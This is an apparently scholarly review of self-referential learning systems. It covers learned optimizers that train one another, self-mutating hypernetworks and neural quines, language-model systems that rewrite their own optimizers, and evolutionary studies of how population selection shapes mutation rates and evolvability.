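Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that FME selected for good ways of self-modifying as well as for good behaviour, so that earlier improvements made later ones easier. That would be the most important result in the paper, but there is a simpler explanation. Hill climbing adds noise to each weight independently, whereas an SRWM update changes whole rows and columns together, by amounts that depend on what the network is doing. Such changes could be better search steps from the start, even if the network never improved at making them.

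A direct test would compare the changes that early and late versions of the network make from equally good starting points. If the late versions' changes helped more often, the network would have learned to improve itself. The paper reports no such test. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* raises a similar objection to recent work on self-improving agents. The published gains are measured at the end of a run, so they do not show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it.

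In the third test, the two levers swapped places at random intervals, so no fixed pattern of choices could succeed. When the network received its reward as an input, FME produced versions that changed their choice after the rewards changed. Without that input, the versions unsurprisingly failed to adapt, because they had no way to detect a swap while running. The success with reward input shows that selection alone can produce a network that learns from reward, although the task required only simple learning, which was to stay with a lever while it gave rewards and switch when it stopped.

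This is very little evidence for such an ambitious idea. All three problems have only two actions, the networks are tiny, and the paper doesn't compare FME with SSA or a standard reinforcement learning method. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their evaluation "still minimalistic" and present it as a starting point for larger experiments.

They use the same word for FME itself, conceding that it might count as a minimalistic meta-optimizer. People chose the reward, the length of the runs, the buckets and the preference for high scores, and the network cannot change any of them. What to call the procedure is a separate question from whether it removes the fixed target of learning or moves it into selection.

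FME also resembles portfolio algorithms, an older family of methods that divide computing time among several ways of solving a problem according to how well each is doing. Learning in a portfolio happens in the choice between algorithms, while in FME the versions themselves can also learn and change how they learn. Kirsch and Schmidhuber propose letting versions communicate so that they could cooperate as well as compete, but in their experiments each version ran in isolation.

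Little seems to have come of these plans so far, and no independent group appears to have published a replication. An earlier version of the work appeared at a 2022 workshop as *Self-Referential Meta Learning*. Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), includes a chapter on FME and then turns to language models that generate hypotheses and run experiments. According to Ren and colleagues, one reason for the wider shift toward language models is that they can propose changes in words or ordinary program code, whereas early self-improving systems had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or raw weights, where useful changes are rare.

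## Optimizers and mutation generators that improve themselves

A neural network used as an optimizer has its own weights, so it can in principle train itself. Similarly, a network that generates random mutations can apply them to copies of itself, including the part that generates the mutations. Researchers have built both kinds of system. Both bear on whether the source of the changes can improve along with the network's behaviour, a question FME left open.

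### Ten optimizers that trained one another

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that takes the place of the gradient-descent formula. For each weight of the model in training, it receives the gradient, the weight's current value and running averages of both, and it outputs a change. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, built one that outputs two numbers, a and b, for each weight:

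new w = w + exp(a) · b

The sign of b sets the direction of the weight change, and a mostly sets its scale. With a = −3 and b = 0.5, the weight rises by about 0.025.

Training such an optimizer takes an outer loop. The team scored the optimizer by the average validation error of the models it trained, on about 6,000 small tasks ranging from language modelling to simple two-dimensional functions. They estimated the gradient of this score with an evolution strategy, which changes the optimizer's weights slightly at random and measures the effect. Calculating the gradient exactly would have meant tracing derivatives back through hundreds of training steps.

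The finished optimizer could train a new learned optimizer from scratch. Metz and colleagues compared this to the first time a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, compiles itself. However, a hand-designed optimizer had trained the first learned optimizer, which did not change while training the new one.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, did away with the hand-designed starting point. They created ten learned optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. Their diagram shows three nested layers:

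1. A learned optimizer trains a target model, such as an image classifier.
2. A learned optimizer adjusts the weights of another learned optimizer, so that it gets better at training target models.
3. Population-based training chooses which learned optimizer does the adjusting in layer 2.

Each update in one layer takes many updates in the layer below.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes the method in layer 3 as two steps. "Exploit" copies the weights and settings of a better-performing member of the population, and "explore" changes the settings at random. In the 2021 experiment, the system carried out these steps by drawing two optimizers at random about every three hours and comparing how well they trained models on 100 tasks. It kept the winner's weights and the winner's trainer, which is the optimizer that had been adjusting those weights. Half the time,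 it then switched to a different trainer from the population. With a 10% chance, it also changed the number of training steps to run before each gradient calculation, choosing 200, 300, 400 or 800.

An optimizer can spread by winning contests, and keeping the trainer means it can also gain influence when the optimizers it has trained win. The contests therefore indirectly reward skill at improving optimizers, whereas FME gives a network no credit for its successors.

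The population ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, or 120 million core-hours. At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, as expected when untrained optimizers train each other. After several days, they matched Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, when Adam used one learning rate for all the tasks. Progress then sped up because the improved optimizers were better at training each other. By the end, they beat Adam even when it used the best learning rate for each task.

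Nobody gave the population a working optimizer, so the experiment shows that random optimizers can bootstrap themselves under selection. It is weaker evidence that self-training is a good way to produce a working optimizer. The speed-up is consistent with a feedback loop, but Metz and colleagues report no run in which Adam trained the same optimizers with the same computing power. For the final comparison, they used the kinds of tasks that the optimizers had trained on and tuned only Adam's learning rate. In the 2020 experiments, which included more thoroughly tuned competing optimizers, the learned optimizer did slightly better on average but worse on some tasks.

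People also chose the tasks, making them varied enough that an optimizer that did well on them could also train optimizers. The learned optimizers still relied on gradients, and none of them could change how the system calculated those gradients or ran the contests. The system used a short list of rules for copying winners in place of a further outer optimizer.

Learned optimizers now take far less compute to train because people have designed better training methods. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained learned optimizers in less than seven hours of H100 graphics processor time. One of their optimizers beat well-tuned versions of AdamW and Muon, two strong hand-designed optimizers, at pretraining GPT-2 language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. The team put more of the training into the long runs where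 earlier learned optimizers had failed, and added supervision from experts to keep the training stable.

### An evolution strategy that searches for its own parameters

Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, built a self-training optimizer that uses no gradients at all. An evolution strategy keeps a mean and a spread for each number it is trying to find. In every generation it draws candidates around the mean, scores them, and moves the mean towards a weighted average:

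new m = (1 − α) m + α (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Suppose the mean m is 0, α is 1, and the candidates are 1, −2 and 3, with 3 scoring best. Weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 move the mean to 2.6. Putting all the weight on the best candidate moves it to 3, which amounts to hill climbing.

People usually fix both α and the weights for each rank in advance. In the learned version, a network with fewer than 500 parameters computes the weights from the candidates' scores and α from the recent history of the search. These parameters are themselves numbers that an evolution strategy can search for. The self-referential version starts with random parameters and repeats two steps:

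1. Draw many candidate settings for the parameters, run the strategy that each one defines on a set of test functions, and score it. The current strategy uses these scores to update the mean and spread of the search.
2. Every five generations, check whether a candidate has improved on the best score so far. If so, that candidate becomes the current strategy. The search continues from its parameters, with the spread reset to a fixed value.

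The first step is initially little better than random search, because the strategy that processes the scores is itself random. Early progress therefore depends on the second step, ordinary hill climbing. As better strategies replace the random one, the first step should also become more effective.

Lange and colleagues compared this loop with two other ways of training the same network. One used CMA-ES, a standard hand-designed evolution strategy. The other used a learned strategy that was trained beforehand and then frozen. They averaged the results over five runs.

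The frozen strategy improved the training score fastest, but the strategies it produced did poorly on simulated robots, which were not part of the training. Those produced by CMA-ES and by the self-referential loop did well on the robots. The team speculate that self-reference guards against overfitting, because the strategy has to both solve the test functions and keep improving itself.

CMA-ES doesn't fit that explanation well, since it avoided overfitting without any such pressure. The frozen strategy may instead have been poorly suited to the task. It had learned from 50-generation searches over at most ten variables, and it now had to adjust a few hundred parameters over a much longer search. Lange and colleagues observed elsewhere that the part that sets α can perform poorly over long runs. The experiment shows that a self-referential loop can compete with a good hand-designed optimizer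 on a small problem, but not that it has an advantage.

A follow-up, *Evolution Transformer* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024), applies self-reference to the training data rather than the update rule. In the basic version, a transformer learns to act as an evolution strategy by imitating searches that other algorithms have carried out. In the self-referential version, altered copies of the transformer carry out the searches, a filter keeps the most successful ones, and the transformer learns to imitate those. This version can start from random weights and needs no outside teacher, but gradient descent still makes every change to the transformer's weights.

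### Programs that rewrite the programs that improve them

With a language model, an optimizer can be a piece of code or text instead of a set of weights. In *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an optimizer is a program that writes prompts, and the prompts instruct a language model to improve other programs. Because optimizers are programs too, they can work on each other. The system keeps one population of task programs, which try to solve a mathematical problem, and one of up to 50 optimizers. Each round goes as follows:

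1. The system picks several optimizers, mostly highly rated ones, and gives them all the same task programs.
2. Each optimizer produces a new task program, and a fixed evaluator scores it.
3. The optimizers' ratings change according to whose program scored higher. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a win between two equally rated optimizers moves 16 points from the loser to the winner.
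4. One optimizer rewrites a sample of the others into a new optimizer. The newcomer starts with a rating based on theirs.

The ratings are relative because the task programs keep getting better. An optimizer that greatly improved a poor early program may be no better than one that slightly improves an excellent late one. Comparing optimizers on the same programs at the same time avoids this problem and takes no extra computation, since the system has to score the new task programs anyway.

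The experiments included two problems with room for improvement. The kissing problem is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball, here in 11 dimensions. The circle problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Liu, Guo and colleagues gave each system a budget of 10 million tokens per run and also tested versions with parts removed. The table gives the average best score, where 1 matches a reference solution from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolving system.

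| System | Kissing problem | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| One handwritten optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
| 50 hand-picked optimizers that never change | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Optimizers rewrite each other, all ratings equal | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Optimizers rewrite each other, random ratings | 0.739 | 0.964 |
| Best evolved optimizer, frozen and used alone | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Full Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

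On the kissing problem, optimizers that rewrote each other without meaningful ratings did about as well as the handwritten optimizer. Nearly all of the gain appeared only when the ratings reflected results. Self-rewriting produced variety, which became useful when a fixed evaluator selected among the variants.

Selection without rewriting is harder to judge. The pool of 50 unchanging optimizers did very badly on the kissing problem, even worse than a single handwritten optimizer, so the pool may have been weak. On circle packing, the pool scored as high as the full system. Freezing the best optimizer also preserved most of the advantage on the kissing problem, although that optimizer had benefited from an earlier evolutionary run not counted in its budget. Each system had only a few runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

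A third problem was to place 11 points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. The handwritten optimizer reached high scores quickly. Escher-Loop's best run ended with a slightly higher score, but its best optimizer did worse than the handwritten one when frozen and used alone.

The evolved optimizers acquired new methods. When a search stalls, some warn the language model or show it more varied earlier programs. Some list useful features of past attempts. But an optimizer's rating depends only on the task programs it writes, so one that excels at rewriting optimizers gets no credit for that unless it is also good at improving task programs. By contrast, the 2021 contests between learned optimizers gave an optimizer some credit when optimizers it had trained won. The evaluator, the rating formula and the weights of the language model (Gemini 3 Flash) never change.

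In *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026), a language-model agent edits a neural network's optimizer while the network trains. The agent works from a prompt, a playbook of lessons and a library of code, which a second agent revises between runs. By design, the second agent cannot revise its own instructions, so the system improves how it trains networks using a fixed method of improvement.

After five generations, the revised materials raised the score of agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 from 10.5 to 14.3 on the three tasks used for evolution. A score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the standard training recipe. The same agents improved on four of six unseen tasks, but their overall score on the six fell. With the same materials, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 did better overall on the unseen tasks. Lu and colleagues also found that performance on unseen machine-learning tasks peaked early,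 as later generations increasingly fitted the three training tasks. A top level that rewrites itself would also risk overfitting, because its changes would have to pass the same kind of test.

### Networks that copy themselves

Mutation generators grew out of a different tradition, which began with networks that output copies of their own weights. Chang and Lipson (2018) built one in *Neural Network Quine*, named after the quine, a program that prints its own source code.

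As in Schmidhuber's 1993 design, every weight has an address. The network receives one address at a time and outputs that weight's value. It has 20,100 adjustable weights, plus a random input layer. That layer has to be fixed because if it were adjustable, each of its weights would need an address, each address would need an input, and the connections from that input would add more weights.

Training minimised the sum of the squared differences between the network's actual weights and the weights it predicted. A network whose weights are all zero copies itself perfectly, but this solution is useless. Gradient-based training from ordinary random weights reduced the average error per weight from 0.067 to 0.040. The team then alternated training with "regeneration", which replaces all the weights with the network's predictions, and the error fell to 0.0065. Regeneration without training in between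 quickly drove the weights to zero.

Chang and Lipson also trained a quine to recognise handwritten digits. It reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for an identical network that only classified digits. As training went on, the quine became better at classifying and worse at copying itself, even though the training objective included both.

*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) questions whether neural quines, which are networks trained to output their own weights, replicate at all, because the machinery that trains them and installs the copied weights is outside them. It adds that a network trained only to reproduce its weights cannot evolve. Small copying errors also build up. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) reports that after some generations, quines lost the ability to do their task besides self-copying.

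*Recursively Fertile Self-replicating Neural Agents* (Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev, 2021) tackled this infertility. As Pedersen and colleagues describe the method, training made the networks act as "sinks", so a parent with slightly wrong weights still produced a child close to the original. Part of each network passed to the child unchanged, and the network generated the rest. The children could vary only in ways the training had specified. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (2022) points out that backpropagation created the initial conditions for these fertile networks.

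In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024), each network carried a binary string that described its design, and it learned both to copy this string and to classify data. Copying errors served as mutations, and better classifiers had more offspring. Over 6,000 generations of 1,000 networks, the mutation rate itself evolved. Gradient descent still trained every network in every generation, so networks inherited their parents' designs but not what their parents had learned.

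### Hypernetworks that mutate their own copies

Pedersen and colleagues removed gradient descent. Their Self-Referential Graph HyperNetworks build on hypernetworks, networks that generate the weights of other networks. A graph hypernetwork takes a graph of the target network as input, in which each node stands for one component, such as a layer. It represents each node as a list of 32 numbers, adjusts the list according to the node's connections, and turns the result into weights for that component.

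The self-referential version has two parts that write weights. A deterministic part writes the policy, the small network that plays the game, and always writes the same weights for the same policy design. A stochastic part writes random changes for copies of the hypernetwork itself. To produce and test a child, the system does the following:

1. Copy the parent exactly.
2. Give the parent a diagram of its own architecture. Its stochastic part generates a change for every adjustable weight in the copy, including the weights of both writing parts.
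3. Add these changes to the copy, which becomes the child.
4. Have the child's deterministic part write a policy, let the policy play the game, and record its score as the child's fitness.

For each weight, the second and third steps come down to:

child's weight = parent's weight + r · s + ε

Here s is a random number that the stochastic part generates, and r is a mutation rate between 0 and 1 that the parent computes separately for each node. ε is noise that is always present, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If s is 0.06 and r is 0.5, their product changes the weight by 0.03, which is thirty times the standard deviation of the noise. If r is 0.01 instead, the change is 0.0006, which is less than that standard deviation.

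The weights that determine r also change, so a child can inherit a high or low mutation rate and pass it on with further changes. A higher rate makes the child's own offspring more varied and less like their parent. Selection affects the rates only through the scores of the hypernetworks that carry them.

A lineage whose rates fell to zero could get stuck, because it would no longer generate the changes needed to raise them. The constant noise guards against this. As a second safeguard, the parent in the main experiments computes five candidate rates for every node and uses the highest. If the five are 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, r is 0.03. Mutation stays low only while all five rates are low, so a rise in one of them is enough to increase it again.

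Several parts of the process lie beyond the hypernetwork's control:

| Fixed part | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer of the stochastic part | Random weights | Lets a small network generate changes for all its adjustable weights |
| Constant noise | Standard deviation of 0.001 | Prevents mutation from stopping completely |
| Clipping | Generated changes within ±0.1 (±1 in one experiment), weights within ±20 | Limits how far a child can differ from its parent |
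| Elite selection | The best third survive, and each has two offspring | Decides which hypernetworks reproduce |
| Fitness | The policy's score in the game | Defines success |

The output layer has to be fixed, like the input layer of a quine, because it contains more weights than it can generate changes for.

The random numbers behind s also have a fixed average of zero. If the output layer is a plain matrix, as the paper's term "random basis" suggests, an increase in any weight is therefore as likely as an equal decrease. The network can control how large its mutations are and which weights tend to change together, but it cannot steer them in a direction likely to help. In this respect, it has less control over its changes than an SRWM, which determines the direction of each update.

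### Reversed controls and a walking robot

Pedersen and colleagues first tested the idea on a modified version of CartPole, the pole-balancing game. After 600 generations, the two actions swapped, so the output for "left" pushed the cart right. They swapped back at generation 1,000, and the run ended at generation 1,500. The population had 30 members, and a perfect score was 500 steps.

In all ten runs, each with a different random seed, the best scores collapsed after each reversal and then returned to 500, in most runs within a few generations. None of the five other evolutionary methods recovered consistently from both reversals, although all had found good policies before the first. One of them, OpenES, ended with near-perfect scores only because it had kept its original solution, which became correct again at generation 1,000.

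The comparison is fair in some respects. All the methods used the same population size and policy design, and two of the rivals, GESMR and SAMR, also adapt their mutation rates. GESMR's populations were far more varied than those of any other method but still did not recover reliably, so high variation alone is not enough.

The hypernetworks also have an advantage in how they encode the policy. The rivals evolved the policy's weights directly, while the hypernetwork method evolves a network that generates them. To reverse two actions, a policy can swap the weights that lead to its two outputs. Direct mutation has to change dozens of numbers independently to do this, but a hypernetwork generates all of them from a few shared values, so a single mutation could change them together. The fast recovery may therefore come from this indirect encoding, with or without self-generated mutation. Evolving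 the same hypernetworks with ordinary random mutations would separate the two effects, but the paper does not include that test.

The genetic algorithm was at a further disadvantage because its mutation rate decayed over time. This suits a task that never changes, but it leaves little variation when the controls suddenly reverse. Pedersen and colleagues chose the hypernetworks' settings after preliminary experiments, but they don't describe doing the same for the competing methods. Those methods had all solved the original task within 600 generations, so restarting them whenever their scores collapsed might also have worked.

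LunarLander-Switch is a harder test of the same kind. The policy has to land a spacecraft by choosing among four actions. The order of the actions reverses at generation 600 and returns to normal at generation 1,000. With a population of 300, the hypernetworks recovered quickly from both changes in all three runs. The paper gives no results for other methods on this task, so it offers no evidence that self-generated mutation was necessary here.

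In the last experiment, Ant, the policy controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and the task stayed the same throughout. The hypernetworks scored above 2,000 within 1,000 generations, and their scores were still rising. Pedersen and colleagues put the highest possible score at around 4,000, but a robot that stands still without falling already earns about 1,000. The policies had therefore covered about a third of the range between standing still and the maximum. The experiment didn't compare the hypernetworks with other methods, and it used one mutation rate per node instead of five.

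The team's most ambitious claim is that the hypernetworks learned to regulate their own mutation. In CartPole and LunarLander, the population became more diverse soon after each reversal. In Ant, it became less diverse after a breakthrough. Both changes are consistent with mutation rates that rose when exploration was useful and fell once there was a good solution to refine.

But these measurements show how far apart the members' weights were, which depends on more than mutation rates. After a breakthrough, the descendants of one successful hypernetwork take over the population, and close relatives resemble each other even if the mutation rate stays the same. After a reversal, nearly all members score badly, so more distantly related lineages can survive together. Tracking the rates r would be a more direct test. Repeating the experiments with r held constant would show how much the heritable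 rates contribute.

Generating mutations in this way also takes much more computation than drawing random numbers, as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm does, because each parent has to process a diagram of its own architecture and compute a change for every weight. The amount of computation rises quickly with the size of the policy. A larger policy component needs a larger output layer in the deterministic part, and the stochastic part must then be large enough to generate changes for that layer. Pedersen and colleagues suggest giving the deterministic part's output layer fixed random weights as well, which would save computation but prevent the network from mutating that layer.

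## What selection in a population favours beyond current fitness

The hypernetwork experiments selected only on game scores, but the hypernetworks also inherited mutation rates. Selecting on current scores can still change an unscored trait like this, because a lineage lasts only if its descendants also score well.

*Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans and Witkowski, 2021) illustrates this with two genomes (sets of heritable values), Red and Blue. Red scores higher, but half of its offspring carry a lethal mutation. Suppose Red's score earns it three offspring per generation and Blue's earns it two. On average only 1.5 of Red's offspring live, so after five generations one Red has become about eight and one Blue has become 32. A procedure that kept only the best genome would keep Red every time, because Red scores higher and needs only one healthy child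 to continue its line.

The acceptance rule therefore affects whether selection can favour evolvability, which Frans and Witkowski define as the expected score of a genome's descendants after some number of generations. Meta-learning likewise aims for a high score after a period of learning.

### A mutation size that nobody scores

In their simplest experiment, a genome consists of two numbers. X is the score, and R sets how much X changes in the offspring:

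new X = X + 1.05^R · noise

new R = R + noise

Each noise term is a separate random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At R = 0, X typically changes by about 1, and the typical change doubles with each increase of 14 in R.

Frans and Witkowski compared three acceptance rules, each with 1,000 offspring per generation. Under the first, population selection, genomes with a low X dwindled over several generations before disappearing. The second kept only the genome with the highest X. The third treated all genomes as equally good, which left only random drift.

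R rose steadily under population selection, and X grew increasingly fast. Under the other two rules, R showed no significant trend. Keeping only the best genome gave higher scores than population selection at first, but lower scores later.

The equations explain why R did not rise with a single survivor. All 1,000 offspring had the same parent, and that parent's R determined how widely their X values varied. The winner had a lucky draw in the first equation, which was unrelated to its draw in the second, so its own R was as likely to be below its parent's as above it. In a population, the offspring of different parents also compete with each other. Parents with a larger R produce more offspring with very low X values, but also more with the very high values that survive.

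This depends on the order of the two equations. If each offspring drew its new R first and then used it to change X, the winner would tend to have a high R even with a single survivor. Large mutations are also unusually safe in this experiment, because half of all mutations raise X regardless of size.

In a second experiment, each genome consisted of a position on a grid and 16 numbers that set how far away its offspring were likely to land. Small squares on the grid gave a positive score, and the space between them gave zero. The scores of the squares changed every ten generations. Under population selection, the genomes came to place many offspring on the parent's own position and others 9 or 10 units away, the distance to the neighbouring squares. When the scores never changed, selection instead reduced mutation as far as possible.

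The last experiment evolved small neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a goal. Each genome contained separate mutation sizes for different parts of its network. The genomes then had 50 generations to adapt to a new goal. Scores are negative distances from the goal, so values closer to zero are better.

| How the genomes had evolved | Best score on the new goal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
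| Population selection, goal moved every 50 generations | −2.96 | −2.97 |
| Population selection, goal never moved | −5.20 | −5.20 |
| Single survivor, moving goal | −10.84 | −34.59 |
| Random drift, moving goal | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| No earlier evolution | −2.24 | −9.98 |

Population selection with a moving goal gave by far the best average score, but the best single score came from genomes that started from scratch. Frans and Witkowski think the evolved genomes had probably stopped mutating a part of the network that still needed improvement. The evolved genomes produced reliable, nearly identical offspring, which helps a population adapt safely but limits how much it can improve. The published scores also don't show how much results varied between runs.

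### Parameters that act through other parameters

R is one step removed from the score. A genome could also include a parameter that changes R, another that changes that one, and so on. The order of a parameter is the number of steps between it and the score. In *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (2023), Chris Lu, Sebastian Towers and Jakob Foerster prove that, in a simple setting, keeping only the best member does not select for parameters of order above one, but keeping two or more does.

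A small model, which is an illustration and not the paper's own, shows why the second survivor matters. Each genome has a score x₀, a step x₁ that is added to the score, and a number x₂ that is added to the step. An offspring's values are:

new x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + e₁

new x₀ = x₀ + new x₁

new x₂ = x₂ + e₂

The values on the right are the parent's, except for the new x₁ in the second line. The noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent and have mean zero.

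With one survivor, all offspring have the same parent, and the first two equations together give each one's score:

new x₀ = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + e₁

The first three terms are the same for all the offspring, so the one with the highest e₁ wins. It has a larger step than its siblings, so selection acts on x₁. Its e₂ is unrelated to its score and averages zero, so x₂ only drifts. A further parameter x₃ that changed x₂ would also drift.

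Suppose the two survivors, A and B, are siblings. They were selected for their e₁, so at first their x₂ values are no higher on average than their parent's. In the next generation, each offspring's score includes its own parent's x₂. A higher x₂ in A therefore raises the chance that A's offspring fill both places, and the same is true of B. As a result, the winning line starts, on average, with a higher x₂ than the common parent had. New noise in x₂ averages zero, so it does not cancel this gain.

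The advantage grows the longer both lines survive. After n generations, an inherited x₂ has added n(n + 1)/2 times its value to the score, which is three times its value after two generations and six times after three. An x₃ takes one more generation to affect the score, so both lines must survive for longer before selection can act on it. Two lines can coexist for any number of generations, but long coexistence is less common, so selection should weaken as the order rises.

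In the example below, a parent with (x₀, x₁, x₂) = (10, 0, 0) has two offspring, A and B. A draws e₁ = 2 and e₂ = 0, and B draws e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 3. From then on, every survivor has two offspring, one with e₁ = 1 and one with e₁ = −1, and x₂ no longer mutates.

| Generation | A's line | B's line | The two survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 2, 0) | (10, 0, 3) | One from each line |
| 2 | (15, 3, 0) and (13, 1, 0) | (14, 4, 3) and (12, 2, 3) | One from each line |
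| 3 | (19, 4, 0) and (17, 2, 0) | (22, 8, 3) and (20, 6, 3) | Both from B's line |

If only one could survive, B's line would have ended in generation 1, when it scored 10 and A's scored 12. A's line would have reached 24 in generation 4, ten points less than B's.

The model assumes that scores can rise without limit, that they are measured without noise, that a high x₂ has no drawbacks, and that each parameter mutates independently. In a neural network, however, changing one weight may affect both the current score and later learning, so even a single-survivor rule could happen to favour better or worse learning.

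When Lu, Towers and Foerster applied the idea to forecasting, adding higher orders helped on some functions and hurt on others. One possible reason appears in the small model. For f(t) = t, the step should stay at 1 and x₂ at 0, and an x₂ of 0.1 would put the forecast off by 5.5 after ten steps. For t², x₂ should be 2, because otherwise the step would need a new correction every time.

People still have to choose how much the highest-order parameter mutates, so the regress remains. Coward, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods*, let that parameter mutate itself. They report that this reduced sensitivity to initial settings in both population-based training and a method that generates training environments for reinforcement learning. The tower of step-size optimizers had a similar benefit.

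### When selection suppresses mutation

Selection may not favour the ability to improve, even when it keeps many survivors. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied populations of 3,600 digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for space. Each had 100 instructions and reproduced faster if it could perform certain logical operations.

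The team first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations, with 50 runs at each rate. The best final scores came from a rate of about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let each organism inherit its mutation rate, with small random changes.

| Mutation rate | Final fitness (power of ten, relative to the ancestor) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the best value, about 4.6 | 14.45 |
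| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

In both cases the evolved rates ended far below the best one. In populations that started at 10, the rates fell past the best one.

A high mutation rate harms offspring immediately, while its benefits come later. At 4.6 mutations per genome, fewer than one offspring in a hundred is an exact copy, and most mutations that have an effect are harmful. When Clune and colleagues put organisms with the mutation rate that was best in the long term in competition with otherwise identical organisms that never mutated, the non-mutating ones won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations. The non-mutating organisms could no longer improve, but the mutating ones died out before this became a disadvantage.

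The team suspected that the cause was a rugged fitness landscape, in which organisms must pass through a valley of worse designs to reach a better one. To test this, they built a much simpler world where fitness depended only on how many of ten positions held a particular instruction. The optimal number changed every 300 generations. With no valley or a narrow one, the populations evolved mutation rates close to the best rate. As the valley widened, the best rate rose and the evolved rate fell, until the evolved rate was orders of magnitude too low.

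Much of this comes from the wait for the right mutations. In one set of contests across a valley, a line with a quarter of the best rate took over in 24 of 250 runs. When one member of the better line started on the far side of the valley, which removed that line's wait, the slower line never took over. The slower line seldom won any given contest, but each change of environment gave low rates another chance to spread. Each reduction in the rate also lengthened the next wait, which favoured further reductions.

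In one self-referential version, the mutation rate also determined how often the rate itself changed, and it still evolved to a poor level. Clune and colleagues conclude that a high fixed rate will often do better than a self-adjusting one on complex problems.

These results are compatible with those of Frans and Witkowski. In the two-number world, large mutations were as likely to help as to harm, and there were no fitness valleys, so R could rise. Where most mutations do harm and the benefits come slowly, selection reduces mutation. Selection also reduces mutation where there is nothing left to gain, as on the grid whose scores never changed. In the self-replicating networks of Shvartzman and Ram, the mutation rate also fell over the first 270 generations, while average fitness rose.

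The same tendency is another possible explanation for the falling diversity among the hypernetworks that controlled a walking robot. Selection may have favoured lower mutation because most changes made the robot worse.

### Bacteria that fell behind and won

In biology, second-order selection means selection for the capacity to adapt. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2020) notes that whether it tunes mutation rates to an organism's advantage is debated. The evidence is clearer that it can favour a genetic background on which later mutations are more beneficial.

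In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) revived bacteria frozen at generation 500 of a long-running experiment. They compared two clones from the line that later took over with two from lines that later died out. The eventual winners were 6.3% less fit at that point. Had the gap stayed constant, the eventual winners would have gone extinct in about 350 generations.

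To find out whether the winners had just been lucky, the team replayed evolution ten times from each clone, for 883 generations. The descendants of the eventual winners ended up about 2.1% fitter on average than those of the eventual losers. This took several mutations, and after the first beneficial one they were still about 4.5% behind.

The winners did better because of how their mutations interacted, not because they mutated faster. The team sequenced four descendants of the winners, which had gained 16 mutations in total, and four descendants of the losers, which had gained 15. Changes to a gene called *spoT* appeared in six of the winners' 20 replays and in none of the losers'. When the team inserted one such change directly, it greatly helped a winner but had no significant effect on a loser. An earlier mutation had given the losers a quick gain but prevented this later one.

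This is strong evidence that evolvability can determine which lineage wins. But it comes from four clones in one population, and not every descendant of a winner could beat every descendant of a loser. It also doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, calculate when selection favours lines with better prospects for further improvement. In a large population, many beneficial mutations compete at once, so a line usually needs several more of them before it can take over. This gives selection time to favour lines with better prospects, even if they are considerably less fit at first. Selection acts much more strongly on how much future mutations help than on how often they occur. In their basic model, a modest increase in the benefit of each mutation helped a line as much as raising its mutation rate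 by orders of magnitude. But a line with no further improvements available can also take over with only a modest immediate advantage.

Selection can favour evolvability much more reliably if the acceptance rule rewards it directly. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, required lineages of another bacterium to switch repeatedly between two forms, each time by a new mutation. Lineages that failed to switch in time died out and were replaced by copies of successful ones. In one of four groups, a gene evolved a repeated sequence that made it mutate about 10,000 times as often as before, and these mutations switched the bacteria back and forth. Extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. Two other groups evolved higher mutation rates across the whole genome, and the fourth suffered a mass extinction.

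Such an advantage depends on challenges that recur. Live Science's *Evolution itself can evolve, new study argues* reports on a December 2024 study that found populations can become better at responding to change as long as their environment does not fluctuate too quickly.

### The greedy form of fitness-monotonic execution

In its greedy special case, FME runs only the current best version of a network. This resembles single-survivor selection, because all new versions come from one parent and are selected only by their own scores.

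If the analogy holds, greedy FME could still favour some kinds of learning. A version that improves itself during its run of 1,000 steps earns more reward in that run, so selection can act on the improvement, as it acts on x₁ in the small model. Except by accident, selection could not favour a way of self-modifying that raises reward only in later versions. A version whose successors keep failing would remain until one of them happened to beat it, and no other lineage would get the chance to do better.

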